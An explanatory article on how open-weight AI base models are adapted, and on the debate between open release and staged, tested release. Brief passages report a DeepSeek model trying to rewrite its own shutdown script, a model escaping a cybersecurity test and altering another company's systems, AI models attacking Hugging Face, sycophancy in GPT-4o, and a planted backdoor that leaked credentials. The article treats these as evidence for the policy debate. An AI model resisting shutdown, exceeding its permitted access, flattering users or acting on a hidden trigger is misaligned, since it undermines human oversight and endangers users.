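# Open release of AI base models and how changes to them reach downstream systems

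## What base models, derivatives and openness are

A base model is a large AI model that one company or institute trains, usually at great expense, and that others adapt into further systems, such as a coding assistant or a translator for a language with few speakers. Some developers publish their base models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publication makes AI safer and its developers more accountable. Much of the disagreement depends on what happens to the adapted systems when someone finds a fault in the base model, fixes it, or withdraws the model.

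A hypothetical hospital wants software that drafts doctors' notes from consultation transcripts. It has neither the data nor the money to train a language model from scratch, so it starts with someone else's and adapts it. Medical note-taking is one of the uses for which developers adapt published models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts.

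### How a base model becomes a derivative

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed layout of arithmetic operations, and a very long list of numbers used in those operations, called weights or parameters. The weights determine what the model does with any text it receives. For each input, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

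Pretraining sets a model's weights, which start out random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. *Introducing Olmicro*, which announced five small models released in November 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, reports between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens of pretraining, depending on the model's size. The smallest model took about a day on one machine with eight GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), and the largest took about a week on sixteen such machines. Leading commercial models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

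A model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once it is in the weights.

In the strict sense, a base model has had only pretraining. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually go on to train it on pairs of instructions and responses, so *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models on population statistics, compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. People adapt both versions, so the term is also used more loosely for any trained model that others build on. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, is a base model only in the looser sense, because the company had already trained it to reason through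 requests. The looser sense matters for tracing faults, because a hospital that adapts a model starts from whichever version it downloads.

The hospital next fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. It might use a few thousand transcripts, each with a note that a doctor approved. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the earlier training, but is much shorter. It produces a derivative, a model made from another model's weights. The hospital is now a downstream developer, a person or organisation that builds on a model made by someone else.

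Weights are a list of numbers, so we can write fine-tuning as addition. If B is the base weights and D is the change fine-tuning makes to each of them, the derivative's weights are B + D. For example, suppose a toy model has three weights, with B = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). If the hospital's training moves them to (0.6, −1.2, 1.9), then D = (0.1, 0, −0.1).

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), who called D a "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and showed that it can be used to change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, calculated D, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The arithmetic requires both models to have the same architecture, so that each number in D corresponds to one in B.

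D can also be stored in a separate file. An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If one block of the base model is a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 16.8 million, LoRA trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the block, and the software adds it to the block when the model runs. The two thin matrices together hold about 262,000 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the block.

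Adapters are cheap enough for individuals to make and share. On Hugging Face, the best-known site for publishing models, hemlang's *Inkling Small Hemlock SFT LoRA* teaches a smaller version of Inkling a scripting language called Hemlock. It was trained on 4,059 conversations. The loading code for another adapter, deburky's *Inkling-Small LoRA*, shows the division between B and D. One command fetches the base model by name, and the next applies the adapter file, which does nothing without the base model.

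Merging combines several derivatives of the same base without new training. If a second hospital has fine-tuned B to write discharge letters, somebody can build B + λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the two hospitals' changes and the λs are scaling factors chosen by trial. In experiments on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that merging two such changes kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialised models, and merging eight kept 91.2%. A merged model has several parents, which is one reason its lineage, the record of which models it came from, is easily lost.

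Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on less hardware, most often by storing each weight with fewer digits. This rounds the weights but otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Inkling has 975 billion weights and needs more than two terabytes of GPU memory at its native precision. The version Thinking Machines compressed this way runs on half as many GPUs, according to a Register article that SoylentNews reposted in July 2026.

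All of these methods copy weights or, in the adapter's case, depend on an exact copy of them. Distillation copies only behaviour. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes it as training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the hospital wanted its note-taker on a tablet, it could collect thousands of notes from the large model and train a small one to produce similar notes. The student has its own weights and can have a quite different architecture. It is a derivative of whatever base model it began as, not of the teacher, even if its notes closely resemble the teacher's.

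Inheritance is the carrying over of a property from a base model to its derivatives. In a derivative written as B + D, where B is the base model's weights and D is the change made to them, the numbers in B certainly carry over, but whether a particular behaviour does has to be tested, because D may strengthen, weaken or hide what B did on its own.

### Degrees of openness

An AI model consists of more than source code. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists code, documentation and data, counting the weights as data, and notes that a developer can open or restrict each of them separately. People tend to call any downloadable model "open source", but the phrase comes from ordinary software, where publishing the source code publishes more or less everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, of which four are enough to follow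 a change from a base model to the systems built on it.

| Degree | Current example | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can change | What an outsider can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The outputs, and whatever the provider publishes about the model | The prompts, and the software that calls the model | Saved prompts and outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | The same, before and after tuning | D, through the training examples and the settings on offer | The training examples; the tuned model stays with the provider |
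| Open weights | Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | The weights, the architecture, and the model's full probabilities for each next token | Any weight, and any filter around the model | A working copy, for as long as the outsider likes |
| Fully open | Olmicro (Ai2) | All of that, plus the training data, the training code and saved copies from during training | The data and the training recipe too, by training again | A working copy, and the means to make another |

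A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed system as one that takes in text, runs a "hidden procedure" that may involve several models and processing steps, and returns text. If GPT-5.6 Sol declined to draft a note about an overdose, the hospital could not tell whether the refusal came from the model's weights or from a filter in front of them. Safeguards, meaning anything meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, can be built into the model or placed around it.

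Hosted fine-tuning lets the customer shape D without holding B. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that this became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, with the tuned models running on Google's endpoints. Where the training happens matters less than whether the customer can take the resulting weights. Thinking Machines also runs its fine-tuning service, Tinker, on its own machines, but Tinker works on open-weight models and customers can download the weights they have trained. A hospital that stopped using Tinker could therefore keep its derivative, whereas one that had tuned Gemini could keep only its transcripts.

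An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. Inkling has a very permissive licence, Apache 2.0, so the hospital may alter the model freely. But the hospital may struggle to run the full-precision version, which needs around eight Nvidia B300 chips. It will also learn little about what Inkling was trained on. The software developer Simon Willison read the training-data documentation at release and found "almost nothing of interest in it". The documentation mentions the open internet, public repositories and unnamed third parties. Other open-weight models have stricter licences. Meta restricts what users may do with its Llama models, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for not counting them as open source.

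A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. For Olmicro, Ai2 also published 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so researchers can look for when a behavior first appeared. Fully open models can also be large. Olmicro's largest has only 2.7 billion weights, but CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports a September 2026 release of models with up to 375 billion. For a model to count as open source, the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the standard definition for software, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that this remains contested.

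*AI openness* puts open-weight models at more than half of all commercially available base models in 2025.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose the base model sometimes writes "milligrams" when a doctor says "micrograms", a thousandfold error. What happens to this fault depends on when someone corrects it and who holds the weights.

If the developer corrects the fault before release, the correction is part of B. Every derivative, including the hospital's, then starts from the corrected numbers, even if the hospital never knew there was a problem. Derivatives also start with any safeguard in B, such as training the model to leave a blank where the transcript gives no dose. If nobody notices the fault in time, every downstream developer starts with it, and some will train it away by luck while others won't. A derivative doesn't necessarily keep the properties it starts with, so the hospital's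 own D might undo the safeguard just as it might remove the fault.

Suppose the developer finds the fault six months after release and publishes a corrected version, which is called a base update. If the change is U, the new base is B + U, but the hospital's model is still B + D. In the toy example, suppose the second weight, −1.2, causes the fault (real faults seldom sit in a single weight) and U is (0, 0.3, 0). The new base is then (0.5, −0.9, 2.0). The hospital's derivative is still (0.6, −1.2, 1.9), so it keeps writing milligrams.

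The correction reaches the hospital's model only if someone applies it. The hospital could fine-tune again from B + U, which requires time and the original transcripts and produces a somewhat different D. It could also try adding its old D to the new base, giving B + U + D. This sum is easy to compute if the architecture has not changed, but the resulting model may not take good notes, because training fitted D to B and not to B + U. Either way, the hospital first has to hear about the update, and the developer may not know the hospital exists. Some organisations, called stewards, take on lasting responsibility for an open model, including its documentation, flaw reports and new versions. A steward can publish U but cannot install it in the hospital's model.

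Withdrawing the model works no better, because deleting it from Hugging Face stops most casual downloads but doesn't remove the copy on the hospital's server. Since a release can't be fully undone, two ideas often come up in arguments about release. Staged release means widening access to a model in steps and reviewing the evidence at each one, while stopping is still possible. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

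When the provider of a hosted model changes it on its own servers, everyone who uses the model gets the change at once. If the hospital had been sending transcripts to a hosted model, a correction made on Tuesday night would show up in Wednesday morning's notes. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. But with a hosted model, changes the hospital did not ask for, and might not want, arrive as fast as repairs do, and notes that its doctors had checked and approved may come out differently the next day.

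Changes to a hosted model don't always reach every customer at once, because providers also sell dated snapshots, fixed versions that a customer can keep using while newer ones appear. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring models, the company told developers on 11 June 2026 that the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. This was in line with its usual minimum of six months' notice for generally available models. A hospital using that snapshot would miss a correction to newer versions until it switched, but OpenAI, unlike an open-weight developer, can set the date by which the hospital has to switch.

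Hosted fine-tuning falls between the second case and the third. The provider holds both B and D, but D is still tied to one particular B, and releasing B + U does not by itself change a customer's tuned model. OpenAI keeps tuned models running until it retires their base. It names a replacement for each retired base, but the customer would need a new D for it. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-serve platform will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs.

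## The view that open release makes AI safer and more accountable

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, used his first post on X to link to an open letter in which 25 companies and organisations urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Most of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is about cost, competition and American leadership, but two paragraphs set out a case that publishing weights makes AI safer.

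### The letter and its signatories

A week earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the release rattled investors and led officials in Washington to discuss a crackdown. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing New York Times reporting, lists options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the makers of Chinese open models. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

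The signatories at launch included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) noted the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic never signed, and published a reply warning that people could misuse capable open models for cyber or biological attacks.

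The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to treat distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique, and to address unlawful copying with narrower laws.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition is the wrong response, but none of their requests deals with tracing or correcting modified versions.

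The policy debate has so far mostly favored supporters of open release. In early August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the government's voluntary review of advanced models would exempt open ones. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, said that in late November the administration still supported American open-weight models but was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese ones.

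Both sides stand to make money from the policies they favour. Nvidia sells chips, and models that anyone can run bring it customers beyond a handful of large AI developers. Palantir has an agreement with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies, according to AI Central's newsletter *Cui Bono*. Start-ups of the kind that Y Combinator funds want cheap models to build on. Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to closed models, and both are preparing to sell shares to the public. The New York Times reported that the two companies had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI nevertheless signed the letter. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the paper that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right, but a company's financial interest in a policy does not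 make its arguments for that policy wrong.

### Four arguments

The letter and its supporters make four arguments that bear on safety and accountability. In each version here, the last sentence is the conclusion and the others are premises.

- **Many examiners.** People who examine a model independently find faults that its developer missed. Anyone can examine published weights, whereas the provider of a hosted model decides who may study it and how closely. Therefore people will find and fix more of the faults in an open model.
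- **Single points of failure.** Attackers can breach a closed model, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If much of the economy relies on a few closed models, one such failure harms a great many users at once. Therefore society is safer if it relies on a variety of open models as well.
- **Defenders' access.** Attackers use advanced AI. Defenders without comparable models will struggle to detect their attacks or to rehearse for them. Therefore defenders need capable models that they can run and adapt themselves.
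- **Users' power to check.** A developer chooses what its model refuses, favours and leaves out. Someone who holds the weights can test for those choices, change them, and keep the result without asking permission. Therefore open release makes developers more accountable to the people who use their models.

The argument about single points of failure conflates two kinds of failure. Open weights clearly help when a provider's servers go down or it withdraws a model, because a hospital with its own copy can keep working. They may not help when the fault is in the weights, since every derivative starts from those weights. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A serious fault in Qwen could also be a single point of failure, and would be hard to repair. Having many separately trained base models protects against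 this, but publishing weights increases their number only if more organisations train their own instead of adapting the same few. The argument therefore depends on how often faults carry over to derivatives and how many base models people build on.

Supporters of the argument about defenders can point to a recent case. According to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which contained the attack with a Chinese open-weight model after the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 interfered. But the argument's premises only establish that defenders need capable models, and a provider could offer vetted defenders a hosted version with fewer safeguards. To justify open release, supporters must also claim that vetting would be too slow or exclude too many people,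 and that attackers would gain less than defenders from the same release. The letter contains no evidence for either of these factual claims.

The argument about users is strongest where they would otherwise have to trust the provider. If a model on a hospital's own server refuses to draft a note about an overdose, the hospital can trace the refusal to the weights and remove it with further training, though the same training would also let a poisoner discuss overdoses with the model. The hospital can also keep its transcripts on site, where no provider's privacy policy applies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and adds that they remove the possibility of gatekeeping.

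Users can escape a developer's choice without making the developer answer for it. The hospital can retrain its own copy without the developer hearing about the refusal, and the next customer then downloads the same model. Fuller accountability requires users to report what they find and someone to act on the reports.

### Whether control over a closed model protects anyone

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", because once weights are public nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the power to revoke access comes from a provider's contract with its customers, not from the model, so it works only on those customers. The people Amodei worries about "were never customers", and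 they can use one of the two million open models already on Hugging Face. Most of the developers that publish the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also beyond the US government's reach.

Krikorian is right about the contract, but anyone who wants to misuse a hosted model has to become a customer or break in. If the provider cuts off his access, he can quickly switch to the best open model when it is about as capable, but when the hosted model is far ahead, he loses whatever only that model could do for him. Krikorian's argument therefore works well against restricting a model that is no more capable than those already in circulation, and much less well for a release that would be the first of its kind. It also covers only misuse, not the corrections a provider can make for honest customers.

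Krikorian adds that the same open model can run a scam-call operation or a nurse-advice hotline, depending on the software built around it. This suggests putting safeguards in that software, but scammers write their own, so the safeguards restrict only people willing to install them. Krikorian makes much the same objection to revocation.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues against a compromise that several companies seemed to be settling on that year, which he describes as open source behind the frontier and closed source at the cutting edge. OpenAI, for example, published an open-weight model two days before releasing the stronger, closed GPT-5. Brooks studies AI regulation at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and, according to his AI Frontiers profile, used to lead public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the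 open image generator Stable Diffusion.

He concedes that, other things being equal, an open model is easier to misuse than a closed one. People can remove its refusals, sometimes very easily, and it may be impossible to withdraw if a dangerous ability is discovered after release. He also accepts that closed access measurably lowers some risks.

He makes three further arguments for openness at the frontier. First, the developer isn't the only line of defence, because banks can block fraudulent payments and DNA synthesis companies can refuse dangerous orders. Second, restricting a general-purpose technology requires reasonably strong evidence, which he thought was missing in 2025, when even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Third, if open models always trail closed ones, everyone who needs the best model has to rent it from a few firms and can neither inspect nor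 adapt it, a situation he calls digital feudalism.

Brooks's claim about negligible advantages has held up least well. He made it almost a year before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and anyone repeating it now would need to show that it holds for current models. His argument about dependence on a few firms doesn't rely on it. He also says that governments could, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes something similar. Companies would receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they regularly published capable open-weight models, each after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. People who hold these versions of the view disagree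 with advocates of staged release less than the public debate suggests.

### The comparison with open-source software

The signatories begin their letter with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors' work now supports most of the internet. They argue that open code showed transparency to be safer than secrecy, an idea programmers express as "many eyes make all bugs shallow", and that the same may be true of AI.

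If the fault that makes the hospital's model write "milligrams" for "micrograms" were in an ordinary program, a line that converts units would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Anyone who knew the programming language could find the line, see why it gave the wrong dose and correct it. They could then send the correction to the project's maintainers as a pull request, a proposed edit that others review before it goes into the shared version. Rebuilding the program would cost almost nothing.

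Anyone can download Inkling's weights, but nobody can read through them and see why the model writes "milligrams". Examiners mostly have to run the model on many transcripts and count the errors. Having the weights still helps, because examiners can test the model without the provider's limits or filters and record its internal calculations as it works. But they may learn that a fault exists without learning where it came from. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only guess.

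The repair is also different. Someone has to collect examples of correct behaviour, train the model on them, and then retest its other behaviour, which the training may also have changed.

Nobel and colleagues conclude that open weights alone allow neither pull requests nor forks, in which outsiders take a project in a new direction. Apple could build an operating system on other people's published code, but nobody outside Meta could have used Llama 2's weights to build Llama 3. Their conclusion seems right about successor models but too strong about repairs, since an outsider can fine-tune away a fault and publish the result, or publish an adapter that does the same job. However, there is no dependable way to combine such repairs. Two programmers can usually fix different lines of code without conflict, but two fine-tuning runs may change the same weights. The developer may also start its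 next model from scratch, without either repair.

Fully open models, which are released with their training data and code, narrow the difference. An examiner can search the data for documents that led to a model's mistake, then use the code to retrain the model without them. However, few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model.

Even in software, publishing code did not guarantee that anyone would check it. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, compromised web traffic around the world although the code was public. Technology companies then paid for OpenSSL's upkeep, but Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, writes that the money came at moments of crisis and was never enough. She also doubts that inspecting a model lets anyone reliably predict its behaviour, though she still considers openness far better than keeping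 models closed.

The argument that many examiners make a model safer therefore holds only in part. More examiners could still help find faults, because people can find them by testing the model, but whether outsiders catch problems that developers miss is an empirical question. The argument is weakest on fixing faults, where it relies most on the analogy with software. Someone has to pay to retrain the model, and the correction has to reach derivatives that people have already made.

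The arguments about single points of failure and defenders' access hardly depend on the comparison, since a hospital can keep a model running, and a security team can adapt one, without understanding its weights. The argument about users is somewhat weaker, because users can test and alter what a developer did, but without the training data they often cannot find out why the model behaves as it does. This argument also assumes that the people who hold the weights test them. A patient whose notes contain the wrong dose has no weights to examine and has to rely on the hospital to have tested the model.

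## The view that testing and staged access should come before release

Some researchers and companies want developers to test capable models before publishing them, and to widen access in steps while they can still change or withdraw the model. They want this done before release because users may be unable to check for dangerous capabilities themselves. A hospital that downloads a model can test how well it takes notes, but is unlikely to have the staff to check whether it could help someone design a virus. Such a check would also come too late, because everyone else would already have the weights. Most people who hold this view also value open models.

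### Why open weights are harder to manage

Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, start from the fact that nobody controls an open-weight model centrally, which supporters of open release also stress. They say this widens research and makes power less concentrated, and then describe the difficulties it causes.

Whoever runs an open model can leave out any safeguard that is outside the weights. This includes filters that block harmful requests and replies, which providers usually run on hosted models and developers can publish with open ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a test by the evaluator Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 12% with the provider's filters on and 40% without them.

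Users can also alter the weights. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues think better training methods can only make such changes harder. A developer who learns of these changes cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

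The developer also cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Anthropic recently disclosed that people had used its hosted model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's control of the system. If the same people had run an open model on their own hardware, its developer would probably not have detected the misuse.

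Different people, often in different countries, also tend to modify an open model in turn. One person fine-tunes it, another merges the result with a different model and a third compresses it. Any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, and each step makes responsibility harder to assign. Introducing such a behaviour takes little skill or money. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A backdoor is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. When the model encountered the trigger while working as a coding assistant, it revealed the project's credentials.

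Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the July letter, accept part of this account. In joint guidance, they warn businesses that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights, and that organisations running open models may have to supply the missing controls themselves. This is sensible advice for an organisation that wants a safe model, such as a hospital, but it does not address users who don't want safeguards.

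If a model can't do much harm, it matters little that nobody can monitor or recall it after release. The case for holding a model back therefore depends on what it can do, and finding that out requires testing.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei replied to the open letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. The statement is more favourable to open models than his 2023 warning to Congress might suggest. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

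His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. He says it doesn't matter whether that government publishes the weights. His second worry is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Openness matters more here, and he thinks open models may be riskier because developers can't easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them. But he sees no point in stopping American companies from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

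Amodei asks for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would take place before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In his view, the tests should show whether open models are in fact riskier.

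He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, using biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might help an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Giving both sides the same model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes release a fix within days. Broad access could therefore favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. Amodei presents the biological case as a worry and does not claim to have measured it.

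Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also wants the same tests for open and closed models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

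Developers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version an attacker would use. Thinking Machines did this with Inkling before publishing it. Such tests answer the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them.

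Astral Codex Ten notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing does not spell out what should happen to them. If developers can still publish a model that fails the test, the test only informs people. If they can't, mandatory testing will stop some open releases, and supporters of open release are right to treat it as a restriction.

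### Release in stages

Testers can only check for the uses they think of. Under staged release, a developer also learns from what people do with the model while it is still on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how this might work:

1. Selected defenders get early access to the hosted model, so that they can repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to a small group of trusted organisations.
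2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the provider's servers, for example to build software that detects dangerous requests. The provider can still monitor them and revoke their access.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's weights and internal calculations under controlled conditions, which the company compares to crash-testing cars.
4. The public uses the hosted model while the developer looks for kinds of misuse that could get worse without its controls.
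5. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

The company does not treat this sequence as fixed or the last step as automatic. It also acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that every expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse the model. The stages also have to move quickly, or defenders will be preparing for a model that others have already overtaken.

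Staged access also helps catch ordinary faults. If the error that turns micrograms into milligrams is discovered in the fourth stage, the developer can correct it before anyone downloads the weights, so downstream developers don't have to repair their own copies. This argument holds even if fears about biological weapons are exaggerated. But the developer will find only the faults that show up in hosted use, and a hospital that cannot send transcripts off site won't take part until the weights are released.

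Casper and colleagues discuss two ways to let people use a model without giving them all of it. A developer could put some layers on the user's machine and keep the rest on its own server. The two parts then have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. Alternatively, the developer could publish encrypted weights that only work on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current tools can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Inkling.

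In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered scheme in which a model's risk determines who may have it. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific uses, only credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for health and genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier. A single careless or dishonest researcher can turn a verified download into a public release. A sandbox reduces that danger, but it would not give the hospital a model of its own.

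DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open models, adopted a tiered release policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the new model is weaker than the strongest open model, DeepSeek can publish the weights. If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must first analyze it further, reduce the risks and obtain internal approval. If the new model reaches the global frontier in any area, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

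A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore stay closed because it is unusually good at hacking. DeepSeek will also run its tests for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, and approval for hosted use will not count as approval for open release, or vice versa. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not closed any model under the policy.

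### Who sets the threshold

Developers mostly set their own thresholds. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. ChinaTechNews adds that the company has no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses. An internal DeepSeek committee of at least seven people must approve riskier releases. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence would justify the next stage, or what would make it pause.

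DeepSeek's lowest tier also depends on what its rivals publish. If another company releases a more capable model, a DeepSeek model that needed extra approval may no longer need it, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But it also means that a less cautious developer's release can loosen the approval requirements for every developer that uses this rule.

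Özcan and colleagues would give much of the work to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and to specialists in fields such as biosecurity. But specialists don't always agree. In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both concluded that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological weapon, but RAND was far more worried about how soon that might change. Governments can also be secretive. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary reviews.

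These are good reasons to want published criteria and independent testers, but they aren't reasons to have no threshold. A developer that releases a model without testing it has also judged how much risk is acceptable, and nobody else can examine that judgement.

### Whether one country's rules reach far enough

If the United States required testing and only American developers complied, American releases would be delayed while comparable Chinese models stayed available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Few Chinese developers have published safety results. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis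 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released in recent years came with safety results.

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail their tests, wherever they come from. He considers the objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He replies that people mostly get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, all of which American law can reach. Dangerous models would still circulate underground, as other illegal goods do, but they would be less attractive to ordinary users.

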